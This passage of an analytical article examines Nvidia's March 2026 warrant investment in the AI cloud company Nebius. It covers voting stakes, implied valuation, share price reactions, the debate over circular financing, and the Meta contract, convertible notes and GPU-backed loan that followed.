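Nvidia's share of the votes is much smaller than 8.3%. Each Class B share carries ten votes and each Class A share one. Nebius's shares carried about 555 million votes in total at the end of 2025. Nvidia's older shares give it 0.2% of the votes until it exercises the warrant, and exercising the whole warrant would raise that to 3.9%. A family trust set up by Volozh held about 55% of the votes in March 2025.

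| What the percentage measures | Nvidia's shares | Total | Nvidia's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant against all shares before the deal | 21.1 million | 253.0 million | 8.3% |
| Warrant against all shares after exercise | 21.1 million | 274.1 million | 7.7% |
| Warrant and older shares against all shares after exercise | 22.3 million | 274.1 million | 8.1% |
| Warrant and older shares against Class A shares after exercise | 22.3 million | 240.5 million | 9.3% |
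| Votes after exercise | 22.3 million | 576.0 million | 3.9% |

Nebius had 253,898,194 shares outstanding on 31 March 2026, only 0.9 million more than at the end of 2025. The company had therefore not yet issued Nvidia's shares, though it had received the money.

Nvidia's stake also shrinks when noteholders convert their notes into shares. At the price Nvidia paid, owners of the June 2025 notes had good reason to expect shares rather than cash. Converting those notes would add about 19.4 million shares and reduce Nvidia's stake from 8.1% to 7.6%.

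### The implied valuation

At $94.94 a share, the 253.0 million shares outstanding before the deal implied a valuation of $24.0 billion, which investors call the pre-money valuation. The 274.1 million shares outstanding after exercise implied a post-money valuation of $26.0 billion. The difference is the $2 billion that Nvidia paid the company.

The lower figure is more useful for judging what Nvidia thought the existing business was worth. It is about five times the $4.95 billion implied by the share sale of December 2024.

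| Measure of Nebius's size | Amount | $24.0 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $529.8 million | 45 |
| ARR at the end of 2025 | $1.25 billion | 19 |
| Revenue forecast for 2026 | $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion | 7.1 to 8.0 |
| ARR forecast for the end of 2026 | $7 billion to $9 billion | 2.7 to 3.4 |

The price therefore looks extremely high or fairly ordinary, depending on whether Nebius meets its forecasts. The year-end ARR of $1.25 billion comes from The Next Web. On the results call in February 2026, Nebius executives rounded it to $1.2 billion, which would make the multiple 20.

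The Next Web also cited a Motley Fool estimate that the shares traded at about 43 times sales after the announcement. The same article put the company's market value at around $28 billion, which is 53 times 2025 revenue. Motley Fool probably used an earlier share price.

At the lowest multiples in the table, 2.7 to 3.4 times ARR, Nebius's existing $1.25 billion of ARR would have been worth $3.3 billion to $4.3 billion, or 14% to 18% of the valuation implied by the price Nvidia paid. On that basis, the other $20 billion or so depended on growth from capacity that Nebius had yet to switch on.

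Volozh acknowledged on the February call that people had questioned the ARR target when Nebius announced it three months earlier. He said the company had since become more confident because it had secured more power, delivered Meta's capacity and kept to Microsoft's schedule. ARR still had to rise roughly six- or sevenfold within the year to meet the target.

Quartr's *Nebius Group (NBIS) Q4 2025 earnings summary* gives Nebius's medium-term target as an operating profit of 20% to 30% of revenue. At the forecast ARR, that would be $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The $24.0 billion valuation is 9 to 17 times that profit. But Nebius expected an operating loss in 2026, so buyers at $94.94 were relying on it both to grow and to become profitable.

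### Enterprise value and the ClickHouse stake

The $24.0 billion is Nebius's equity value, meaning the value of all its shares. Analysts often prefer enterprise value, which is the cost of the business after a buyer has taken on its debts and collected its cash. If a company's shares are worth $100, it owes $30 and it has $10 in the bank, a buyer of all the shares would pay $100, take on the $30 of debt and get the $10, for a net cost of $120.

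Nebius had $4.13 billion of debt and $3.68 billion of cash at the end of 2025, so its enterprise value was close to its equity value.

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All shares at $94.94 | 24.02 |
| Add debt | 4.13 |
| Subtract cash | 3.68 |
| Enterprise value | 24.47 |
| Subtract the ClickHouse stake, at 25% of $15 billion | 3.75 |
| Value of everything else | 20.72 |

Nvidia's payment adds $2 billion to both the value of the shares and the cash, so the enterprise value does not change.

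There are other reasonable ways to count the debt. Some analysts would include the roughly $760 million Nebius owed on long-term leases. The table counts the June 2025 notes at roughly the $1 billion Nebius borrowed, but noteholders could claim shares worth about $1.85 billion at Nvidia's price. Including the leases and counting the notes at that higher value would bring the enterprise value to about $26.1 billion.

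The last subtraction in the table is for the database company ClickHouse. It raised $400 million in January 2026 at a $15 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *ClickHouse Lands $15 Billion Valuation in AI Database Race* (2026). That was more than double its valuation less than a year earlier. The table uses Nave's February 2026 figure of 25% for Nebius's stake. At the 28% Nebius held after the Yandex split, the stake would have been worth $4.2 billion, but ClickHouse had probably issued new shares to other investors since then.

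The ClickHouse stake therefore accounted for roughly a sixth of Nebius's implied valuation. Selling just over half of it at the January valuation would have raised as much as Nvidia's investment. Nebius might not have got that price, though. ClickHouse is a private company with few potential buyers for such a large block, and investors in a funding round often receive protections that older shares lack.

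Excluding the ClickHouse stake, investors were paying about $20.7 billion for the cloud business and the smaller ventures. That is 39 times 2025 revenue and about 17 times year-end ARR, which is somewhat lower than with the stake included but still very high. Any value in Avride or the other ventures would reduce the amount paid for the cloud business itself.

The low multiples of forecast ARR are also misleading because they compare the company's value in March with revenue it could earn only after spending $16 billion to $20 billion on equipment and buildings. Under its February plan, Nebius would have to take about $10 billion to $12 billion of that from its cash or new investors. If the share price stayed the same, having less cash and more debt or shares would bring its enterprise value to about $35 billion or $36 billion by the end of the year, roughly four to five times the forecast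 ARR.

### The share price on 11 March

Nebius shares closed at $96.43 the day before the announcement, according to RTTNews' *Nebius Shares Jump 16% After $2 Bln NVIDIA Investment*. Nvidia's price was 1.5% lower, saving it about $31 million on the whole purchase. This is a small discount for an investor who could not sell the shares for six months. The companies may have agreed the price a little earlier or used an average of several days' prices.

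The shares opened at $105.14 and traded as high as $114.08. Bloomberg Law reported a price of $110.82 at 11:12 a.m. in New York, and RTTNews reported $112.00 while the shares were still trading. The website Circlo later reported a 16.14% gain for the day, which works out to the same price as RTTNews's, so the shares probably closed at about $112.

At $112, the shares outstanding before the deal were worth about $3.9 billion more than on the previous day. Nebius received only $2 billion, and in return it owed Nvidia 21 million shares, which were worth slightly more than $2 billion at the previous day's price.

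Investors added about $4.3 billion to the value of Nebius on top of Nvidia's $2 billion in cash. If they had thought the deal brought only cash, the share price should have barely moved. Nebius was worth $24.4 billion at the previous close, and adding $2 billion and dividing by the new total of 274.1 million shares gives $96.32, a fall of 11 cents. At $112, those shares were worth $30.7 billion.

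About $360 million of the gain went to Nvidia, whose shares under the warrant had risen from $94.94 to $112 each. The other $3.9 billion went to the existing shareholders. The share price was still about a fifth below its October 2025 record of $141.10.

Circlo reported that other neoclouds also gained that day, with CoreWeave up 9.4% and IREN, a smaller competitor, up 10%. The financial broadcaster Schwab Network credited the Nebius deal with lifting the group in *NBIS Rallies on NVDA Investment, Lifts CRWV, IREN & Other Neocloud Stocks* (2026).

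### Why the shares may have jumped

One possible reason is that investors treated the purchase as approval from a well-informed supplier. Nvidia sells chips to Nebius and its rivals, so it can compare how many chips each company orders and how quickly it installs them. Investors who cannot see this information might think better of Nebius when Nvidia invests $2 billion in it. Nvidia's approval is somewhat weaker evidence, though, because Nvidia also profits when Nebius buys more chips.

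Investors may also have expected Nebius to get new chips sooner. The companies announced no guaranteed supply, but Nvidia said it would support early adoption of its next products. If chips are scarce, supplying Nebius leaves fewer for its rivals, whose share prices should then fall.

The deal could also have made funding cheaper. Lenders may charge less when a company has more shareholders' money to absorb losses and a rich supplier with an interest in its survival. But lower interest alone could hardly have been worth $4.3 billion. If Nebius borrowed all of the $8 billion missing from its 2026 budget, and the deal cut the interest rate by two percentage points, it would save $160 million a year, or $800 million over five years. Funding could explain much more of the gain only if investors had feared that Nebius would run short of money and have to cancel projects.

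Higher expected demand for AI computing is another possible explanation. Nvidia would have little reason to back 5 gigawatts of new capacity if it expected customers to disappear, so the deal might have made investors more optimistic about every company that rents out GPUs.

Martin (2026), in *Nebius Stock Breaks Out After Massive Nvidia Partnership*, pointed to a possible short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, some buy quickly to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further. Short sales of Nebius had increased by 6.1% in the previous month.

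| Explanation | Expected effect on rivals that day | Evidence to look for later |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an informed supplier | Little change | No further jump when Nvidia reports the same stake again |
| Better access to chips | A fall, if chips are scarce | Nebius installs new chips before its rivals |
| Cheaper funding | Little change, unless investors expect Nvidia to fund them too | Lower interest on new loans |
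| Higher expected demand | A similar rise | More customer contracts and steady rental prices |
| Short squeeze | Little change | The price falls back within days or weeks |

The gains in CoreWeave and IREN are strong evidence that chip access was not the main reason. Investors who thought Nebius had moved ahead of its rivals in the queue for chips would not have raised the rivals' value by almost 10%. Nvidia's approval of Nebius alone does not explain those gains either. CoreWeave had already received $2 billion from Nvidia in January, so the March deal did not show any new approval of CoreWeave.

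Higher expected demand and the hope that Nvidia would fund more of the industry fit the rivals' gains best. News from Oracle, which rents out computing capacity on a much larger scale, may also have helped. Circlo noted that Oracle had just disclosed securing more than 10 gigawatts of power and data centers for the next three years. But Martin described Nebius as propping up the AI sector almost alone that morning, which suggests that AI stocks were not rising generally when trading began.

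Nebius's shares rose by 16.1%, about 6.4 percentage points more than the 9.7% average for its rivals CoreWeave and IREN. As a rough estimate, that difference was worth $1.6 billion at Nebius's previous market value. The remaining $2.4 billion of its gain corresponded to the rivals' average rise.

The deal could have been worth more or less than $1.6 billion to Nebius. If it caused the whole group to rise, the shared $2.4 billion was also one of its effects. The comparison also assumes that Nebius's shares usually move about as much as those of the other two companies. If they normally swing more widely, some of the extra gain was unrelated to the deal.

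Prices on a single day also cannot show whether investors judged the deal correctly. Trading volume that day was about 54% above average, which could reflect a short squeeze or ordinary buying after a large announcement.

### The second jump in July

Nebius shares jumped again when Nvidia reported the same stake in July. Nvidia filed after the market closed on Monday 20 July, and the shares rose 3% in after-hours trading, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia discloses 9.3% stake in neocloud computing firm Nebius* (2026). They gained more than 18% on Tuesday, according to Insider Monkey's *Here’s Why Nebius Group N.V. (NBIS) Is a Speculative Growth Play*.

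The filing brought Nebius no money, chips or customers. *Nebius Stock Jumps as Nvidia Reveals Size of Its Stake* (Clark, 2026), an article in the financial magazine Barron's, said the 8.3% figure should not surprise readers. Investors did learn that Nvidia had kept its older shares and could not exercise the warrant before 11 September. Neither fact seems important enough to make the company worth 18% more.

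Part of the rise came from a general rise in AI stocks that day. Before the market opened, Clark put Nebius's gain at 6.5%, compared with 3% to 5% for companies such as CoreWeave and IREN, and wrote that investors were returning to AI shares. About 20 minutes into trading, Nebius was up more than 7% and CoreWeave almost 4%, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美股云计算服务商概念持续活跃 NEBIUS涨超7%* (2026). Cerebras, which makes AI chips, was up almost 5%.

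These early figures show that the whole group was rising, but they can't be compared directly with Nebius's 18% gain for the full day, because its rivals may also have risen further after the first half hour.

The rise may also have been a rebound. Nebius shares had fallen roughly 35% from their 22 June record of $299.86, according to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026). After such a fall, a favorable headline can attract buyers who already wanted to return. Some of them probably also mistook the filing for a new purchase.

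The $775 million GPU-backed loan that Nebius had announced the previous Friday is a poor explanation for Tuesday's jump, because investors had all of Monday to react to it. The loan was, however, evidence of easier funding.

The Moscow Times put Nebius's market value at about $49 billion that day. An 18% rise would therefore have added $7 billion to $9 billion, depending on whether that figure was from before or after the rise. When Nebius actually received $2 billion and a new partnership in March, its market value grew by only $3.9 billion.

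Investors had known of Nvidia's approval since March, yet they reacted again in July. This suggests that approval was not the main reason for the March jump, and that Nvidia's name attracts buyers even when there is little to learn. The July reaction also shows that Nebius shares can move by 18% for reasons that have little to do with the company's business, so the 16% rise in March is a very rough measure of what the deal was worth.

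Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Nebius and CoreWeave within three months of each other. By 20 July, Nebius shares had more than doubled since the start of the year, while CoreWeave's had risen only 2%, according to Clark. An investment from Nvidia was not enough on its own to produce lasting gains. Clark pointed to another reason for Nebius's better performance, a March contract worth up to $27 billion under which Meta would pay for computing capacity rather than shares.

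### What analysts thought

In February 2026, the month before Nvidia invested, ten of the 13 analysts covering Nebius recommended buying the shares, two were neutral and one recommended selling, according to MarketWatch data cited by Saifutdinova. Those ratings reflected customer contracts and growth forecasts, not the Nvidia deal.

Supporters of the deal saw it as a sign that specialized AI clouds have a lasting place beside the hyperscalers. Circlo reported that investors thought it validated the neocloud business model in general, which fits the rise in CoreWeave and IREN shares. Barron's has argued that such investments could be a smart use of Nvidia's spare cash because they make the company less dependent on a few very large customers.

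The Next Web considered the share price high for a company with such large losses. Insider Monkey called Nebius a "speculative growth play" even after the July rise. Some critics questioned how much Nvidia's approval was worth, given that Nebius would spend much of the money on Nvidia's chips.

Investors who accepted the same figures could still disagree about the share price, because they had different expectations of Nebius's ARR in December. The price valued the company at less than three times ARR if it reached $9 billion, but more than five times if it reached only half that, and Nebius would still have spent heavily on buildings and chips in the weaker case.

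## The dispute over Nvidia investing in its own customers

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Critics applied the term to Nebius on the day of the March 2026 deal, because Nebius spends most of its budget on chips and Nvidia is its main chip supplier. But Nvidia's $2 billion would cover only about 7% of what Nebius expected to spend in 2026, and lenders and customers provided most of the rest. The criticism applies more strongly to Nvidia's investments as a whole. In the nine months to October 2026, Nvidia spent the equivalent of about a fifth of its revenue on other companies' shares.

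### How the objection works

Critics describe a loop in which Nvidia funds a customer, the customer buys Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports the sale as evidence of demand, and that demand supports both companies' share prices. The customer can then raise more money and buy more chips. Khan (2026) argued in *How Nvidia's $2 billion investment may 'backfire' on Nebius stock* that this kind of circular flow may be inflating Nebius's valuation.

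Nebius's filings confirm that Nvidia funded it. They also make it very likely that Nebius spends more than $2 billion on Nvidia's chips, since GPUs and their installation account for almost four-fifths of its capital expenditure. But the filings do not state how much Nebius pays Nvidia, and they cannot show whether the investment led to extra purchases. Nebius already had to equip data centers for Microsoft and Meta, so it might have bought the same chips with borrowed money. In that case, Nvidia's money did not create the demand, and the objection is much weaker.

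Under American accounting rules, a supplier must subtract any payment to a customer from its revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return. Nvidia got a right to Nebius shares at close to their market price, so it presumably reports its chip sales to Nebius in full as revenue. Investors cannot tell from Nvidia's total revenue how much came from customers it had funded.

The effect on share prices is also uncertain, because no filing can show why investors bought shares in Nebius and other neoclouds on the day of the deal.

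### The CoreWeave deal of January 2026

Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave six weeks before the Nebius deal. CoreWeave (2026) announced almost the same capacity goal as Nebius and the same early adoption of Nvidia's new products. The share count in the table comes from Fintool, a financial data site, and the figure for Nvidia's earlier stake comes from BNN Bloomberg (2026).

| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
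|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Price per share | $87.20 | $94.94 |
| What Nvidia bought | 22.9 million Class A shares | A warrant for 21.1 million Class A shares |
| Nvidia's stake before the deal | 6.3% | About 0.5% |
| Capacity goal | More than 5 gigawatts by 2030 | More than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
| Nvidia's help in securing land and power | Yes | None announced |
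| Nvidia's promise to buy unused capacity | Yes, in an earlier contract valued at $6.3 billion | None announced |

The last row shows the most important difference. Under a deal first announced in April 2023, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If CoreWeave built a data center to earn $100 million a year and customers rented only $70 million of its capacity, Nvidia would rent the remaining $30 million, as long as the contract covered that site.

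Such a promise makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, because lenders know Nvidia will pay for unsold capacity. It also means Nvidia would pay the most when demand from other customers was weakest. Nvidia says the agreement guarantees it computing capacity when it needs it.

CoreWeave also planned to use Nvidia's "financial strength" to secure land, power and buildings faster. The companies did not explain how, but one way is for Nvidia to guarantee lease payments. By July 2026 Nvidia had promised to cover up to $3.5 billion of data center lease payments if certain AI cloud companies defaulted, according to a statement by its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, quoted by Jon Peddie Research. Kress did not name the companies in that statement.

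Nebius found an outside customer to play a similar role. Five days after the Nvidia deal, Meta agreed to buy $12 billion of dedicated capacity over five years from early 2027, along with additional available capacity (Nebius, 2026). The trade publication Capacity put the whole agreement at up to $27 billion, which leaves up to $15 billion for the additional capacity. If Nebius cannot rent the additional capacity to others, the cost falls largely on Meta rather than Nvidia.

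Nvidia may have made promises to Nebius since then. The German broadcaster DW reported in *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) that Nvidia both invests in companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius and buys cloud capacity from them. Nvidia's future commitments to neoclouds had reached $32 billion by October 2026, but that total does not show how much, if any, was for Nebius.

### Nvidia's other investments

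The Nebius deal was one of several that Nvidia made or announced around the same time. Most of the amounts below come from The Next Web.

| Company | Nvidia's investment | Business with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 billion | Uses Nvidia's chips to train and run its models |
| Anthropic | Up to $10 billion | Uses Nvidia's chips through Microsoft's cloud |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion | Buys chips and sells Nvidia computing capacity |
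| Nebius | $2 billion | Buys chips |
| Lumentum | $2 billion | Sells optical components |
| Coherent | $2 billion | Sells optical components |

The objection does not apply in the same way to Lumentum and Coherent, which supply parts for data center networks. Nvidia's money helps them make parts that Nvidia needs and does not pay for Nvidia's own products.

Nvidia invested 15 times as much in OpenAI as in Nebius, so OpenAI matters far more to the dispute. Nvidia's spending also grew quickly after March. In *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune that Nvidia bought $58.1 billion of other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. The Nebius investment was 3.4% of that total.

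### What the critics argue

Questions about circular financing predate the Nebius deal. In September 2025, after Nvidia announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, Kahn (2025) asked in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* what share of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) described that investment as the latest in a series of circular deals that had lifted AI companies' valuations.

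In *Is Nvidia Investing In CoreWeave, Or Its Own Next Quarter?*, Jain (2026) set out the skeptics' case that Nvidia's capital and a guaranteed supply of GPUs help CoreWeave get very large loans, which it spends on more Nvidia hardware. Jain called the result "synthetic demand". By this argument, a $2 billion investment could lead to many times that amount in chip sales.

The timing of Nebius's next fundraising fits this argument. Within days of Nvidia's payment, Nebius (2026) set the terms of a $4.0 billion sale of convertible notes, up from $3.75 billion. But Meta had just signed its new contract, which gave investors another good reason to lend.

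The interest rates don't suggest that Nvidia's involvement made borrowing much cheaper. Nebius agreed to pay 1.25% on five-year notes, up from 1.00% on similar notes in September 2025, and 2.625% on seven-year notes, down from 2.75%. A full comparison would also include the conversion prices and repayment amounts. Nvidia's investment may have helped Nebius borrow more, even if it didn't lower the rate.

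Tunguz (2025), a venture capitalist's analysis, compared Nvidia's plans for OpenAI with telecom suppliers' loans to their customers around 2000. Lucent and Nortel, two large makers of telephone network equipment, lent money to young telephone companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. The loans increased sales while investors were eager to fund such companies. When that enthusiasm ended, many of the borrowers went bankrupt, and their suppliers lost both the loans and future orders.

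A year later, Tunguz (2026), in *NVIDIA's $108b Quarter*, pointed to signs that Nvidia was giving its customers more credit. Its average time to collect payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. Customers' unpaid bills grew by 64% while revenue grew by 18%. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain customers with strong credit ratings, a description that seems to fit the hyperscalers better than a company such as Nebius. Tunguz also counted $101 billion of Nvidia shareholdings in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips.

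The technology writer Ed Zitron makes a harsher accusation in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*, published in Where's Your Ed At. He argues that Nvidia can keep growing only by persuading the largest companies to spend $100 billion a year each or by "artificially inflating its revenues". Neoclouds, government-backed projects and companies' own data centers together buy about as much from Nvidia as the hyperscalers do, but Zitron found little evidence of large government-backed projects. If he is right, neoclouds are a larger part of Nvidia's market than its sales categories suggest. Nvidia said in August that its government-backed business had more than tripled in a year, but mainly through regional neoclouds, which only partly answers his doubts about large government-backed projects.

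James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, is more concerned about risk than about false demand. He told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its stakes in customers. If Nebius ran short of tenants, it would order fewer GPUs, and the 21 million shares under the warrant would lose value.

### Who paid for Nebius's spending in 2026

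By November 2026 Nebius expected capital expenditure of about $27 billion for the year. The table compares that figure with the main sums available to the company. Cash from different sources goes into the same accounts, so nobody can trace a chip purchase to a particular source.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start of the year | $3.7 billion | 14% |
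| Nvidia | $2.0 billion | 7% |
| Convertible notes sold in March | $4.3 billion | 16% |
| Convertible notes sold later in the year | $5.75 billion | 21% |
| Customer prepayments, January to June | About $4.4 billion | 16% |
| Loan secured on GPUs, July | $0.8 billion | 3% |
| Other sources | About $6 billion | 22% |

The "other sources" row is the amount left over, which later prepayments, revenue and further borrowing would have to cover. The calculation assumes that Nebius spent everything it raised on equipment and sites. The prepayment figure may include some unpaid bills.

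If GPUs and their installation took almost four-fifths of the budget, they cost about $21 billion. Nvidia's $2 billion would have covered less than a tenth of that, even if Nebius had spent it all on chips. Noteholders provided five times as much as Nvidia, and customers' prepayments were more than twice Nvidia's contribution.

These amounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that Nvidia is paying for its own sales to Nebius. Jain's argument could still be right, since some noteholders may have lent only because Nvidia had invested.

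### The replies

Nvidia's defenders can point out that the company would hardly need such a deal to improve its results. Nvidia reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the last quarter before the deal, so the $2 billion Nebius investment was worth less than three days of sales.

That reply is weaker for Nvidia's investments as a whole. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026 and roughly $294 billion over the nine months. The $58.1 billion it spent on shares was about 20% of the nine-month total. Some of that money went to suppliers and other companies that are not customers, but far too little of the spending can be traced to dismiss the question on size alone.

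In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress said that AI labs backed by Nvidia's balance sheet would contribute "roughly a quarter of our business next year". The rest would come from customers that had strong credit ratings or were backed by a company that did. Kress acknowledged that some people would call the support circular financing, but argued that the labs have fast-growing demand and lack only the credit history to finance data centers themselves. If a lab failed, Nvidia expected to move the chips to another customer. That would be much harder if many AI companies were in trouble at once.

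Another defense, and a good one in Nebius's case, is that outside customers ultimately pay for the capacity. Microsoft and Meta earn large revenues from software and advertising, and they signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. By contrast, many of Lucent's and Nortel's borrowers were young companies with few customers of their own.

But a large contract does not prove that demand will last. *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* (Kindig, 2026) describes the pessimistic view that hyperscalers rent from neoclouds to shift spending from their capital budgets to operating expenses. They could stop renting when the contracts end, while Nebius would still own the equipment.

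Outside customers may also be less independent of Nvidia than they look. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for cloud computing, and Microsoft rents capacity from Nebius, which buys chips from Nvidia. Some of Nvidia's money could therefore reach Nebius through Microsoft, but the companies have not disclosed which models Microsoft runs on Nebius's equipment, and Microsoft has plenty of money of its own.

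Buying shares in a customer also differs from lending to it. A telephone company that borrowed from Lucent had to repay the loan on schedule or risk bankruptcy. Nebius never has to repay Nvidia, so the investment makes Nebius less likely to fail. Nvidia takes more risk than a lender would, but it also benefits if the shares rise.

This difference does not remove the circularity. If a customer spends $100 of its supplier's money on the supplier's products, no outside cash comes in, whether the supplier lent the $100 or bought shares with it. This might even be an inexpensive way for Nvidia to buy shares. Its gross margin is about 75%, so chips that sell for $2 billion cost it roughly $500 million to make. If Nebius had spent all $2 billion on chips that Nvidia could not otherwise have sold, Nvidia would have got its stake for about a quarter of the price.

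Nvidia says it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. Kress expected limited supply to hold revenue growth to about 70% in the next financial year, while customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100%. If supply was the limit, Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else, and its investment in Nebius changed who received them without raising total sales. This is probably the best answer to the charge of synthetic demand, though the forecasts include those of companies Nvidia has funded.

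Nvidia has also begun to offer support that looks more like lending. It promises to pay some neoclouds for part of a data center's capacity, even if it doesn't use that capacity, and in return gets a share of their rental revenue above the guaranteed amount. "We're not making loans," Kress said of these deals. Banks and other investors provide the money, but they do so because Nvidia has agreed to bear part of the risk.

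Nvidia's guarantees are even larger. By October 2026 they totaled $118 billion, including $105 billion for a data center project in Ohio that OpenAI will use. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing equipment there (Nvidia, 2026).

Some investors see these connections as a strength. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the Dutch bank ING, told DW that the deals help companies reach more customers and that the spending appears to be based on "genuine demand". He saw no risk to the industry as a whole. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, acknowledged the connections but thought the largest companies had enough cash to limit the danger in the near term. He was more worried about higher interest rates, because many AI companies do not expect large profits for years.

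In 2025 Huang had given a more direct commercial reason for investing in AI companies. Fortune (2025) reported that he wanted Nvidia's chips to run all the leading AI models. That is a normal aim for a supplier facing competition, even when demand is strong. It is also a reason to fund customers that other investors might not back on the same terms.

### The debt market and the SEC inquiry

Investors in Nvidia's debt became more worried about these commitments in July 2026, when newspapers reported that the company might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's Ohio project. The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a company fails to repay its debt, had its largest rise within a day since active trading began in November, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). The reports pushed the cost of insuring $10 million of Nvidia's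 debt for a year from $40,000 to $82,000, based on figures in The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. That was still less than 1% of the amount insured, so investors thought a default was unlikely.

In November 2026, news organizations reported that the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was investigating Nvidia's accounting, including whether the company's disclosures had misled investors. The investigation was at an early stage and might not lead to charges. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November, the day Reuters reported the inquiry, according to *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026).

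The reports on the inquiry mentioned a change in how Nvidia discloses sales by country, which removed Singapore from its published figures. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* said it was unclear whether the change and the inquiry were connected. The reports did not link the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in customers, so it is not evidence that the SEC objects to deals like the one with Nebius.

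## How the expectations of March 2026 compared with results by November 2026

By November 2026 Nebius had signed more customers and spent far more than it had planned in February, but it expected revenue for the year to be at the bottom of its forecast range. Third-quarter revenue rose 571% to $980.8 million. The shares fell nearly 17% on the day of those results, and later that month they traded slightly below the $94.94 Nvidia had paid in March.

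### The Meta contract of March 2026

Nebius and Meta signed their second contract on Friday 13 March, two days after the Nvidia deal, and announced it the following Monday. The $12 billion of dedicated capacity averages $2.4 billion a year over five years, four times as much as the contract they signed in November 2025.

Meta's commitment to buy up to $15 billion of unsold capacity lasts until five years after Nebius first installs that capacity. If a startup rented a cluster for its first two years and Nebius then found no other customer, Meta would presumably have to rent it for the remaining three. Nebius can therefore try to earn higher rates from smaller customers with much less risk of empty data centers. If Nebius delivers late, Meta pays reduced monthly fees.

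Nvidia's investment probably did not produce this contract. Two days is too short to negotiate an agreement worth up to $27 billion, so Meta must have settled most of the terms before the Nvidia deal became public. However, Meta may have known about the deal in advance. The capacity will run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which were not yet on sale, and Nvidia's promise to support early adoption could have reassured Meta that Nebius would get them on time. Nvidia could also have invested because it knew that Nebius was about to win a large order for capacity using Nvidia's next chips.

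### The convertible notes of March 2026

On 20 March, nine days after the Nvidia deal, Nebius completed a sale of $4.34 billion of convertible notes (Nebius 2026). The table compares them with its September 2025 notes.

| Notes | Interest | Repayment per $1,000 | Conversion price above share price | Cost per year if repaid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, five years | 1.00% | $1,150 | 50% | About 3.8% |
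| March 2026, five years | 1.25% | $1,200 | 57.5% | About 4.9% |
| September 2025, seven years | 2.75% | $1,150 | 50% | About 4.6% |
| March 2026, seven years | 2.625% | $1,200 | 55% | About 5.1% |

The terms of the March notes are a trade-off for Nebius. It will pay more if it has to repay the notes in cash, but the share price has to rise further before noteholders gain from converting.

Nvidia's investment probably helped Nebius by raising its share price. Nebius shares closed at $116.33 on 17 March, the price the company used to set the terms of its convertible notes (Nebius, 2026), compared with $96.43 before the Nvidia deal. Most of that rise came on the day of the deal. The notes convert into about 23.8 million shares. If Nebius had set the conversion prices the same percentages above the older share price, the notes would have converted into about 28.7 million. The difference is roughly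 2% of the company, which existing shareholders keep if the notes convert.

Nvidia's $2 billion also gave lenders some protection against losses. But Nebius had raised about as much in September 2025, days after signing the Microsoft contract and without new money from Nvidia. Its February plans already included borrowing, so it would almost certainly have borrowed in 2026 even without Nvidia's investment. The Meta contract gave lenders a good reason to lend to it.

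### The first secured loan

In July 2026 Nebius borrowed $775 million against chips it had already installed and the payments due under one customer's contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs*, reported that the Japanese bank MUFG led the loan and that lenders offered much more than Nebius wanted. The loan is due on 31 October 2030. Its interest rate is 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, an American benchmark for overnight borrowing, or about 6.8% at the time.

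In a typical loan of this kind, the customer's monthly payments go first to interest and repayments, and the borrower keeps the rest. Nebius's customer has an investment-grade credit rating, meaning rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. The lenders therefore depend less on Nebius's finances, though Nebius still has to keep the chips running or the customer may stop paying.

The loan has a higher interest rate than the convertible notes, but the lenders get no right to shares. It is also probably much cheaper than selling shares. Interest on $775 million at 6.8% is about $53 million a year, or roughly $225 million by October 2030 if Nebius repaid nothing before then. If Nebius had sold $775 million of shares, the buyers would have made more than that if the price rose by more than 29% over the same period, and people who buy such a volatile share generally expect a larger gain.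 But Nebius must pay the lenders even in a bad year.

No Nvidia guarantee of the July loan has been disclosed, and the lenders' main protection was the customer's contract. Stanciuc put Nebius's contracts with Microsoft and Meta at more than $40 billion. The July loan was about 2% of that amount, and Stanciuc reported that Nebius planned to borrow in the same way again.

### Results against the February forecast

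Nebius raised its spending plans twice after February and its target for contracted power at least twice, but not its revenue forecast.

| For 2026 | February forecast | May and August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
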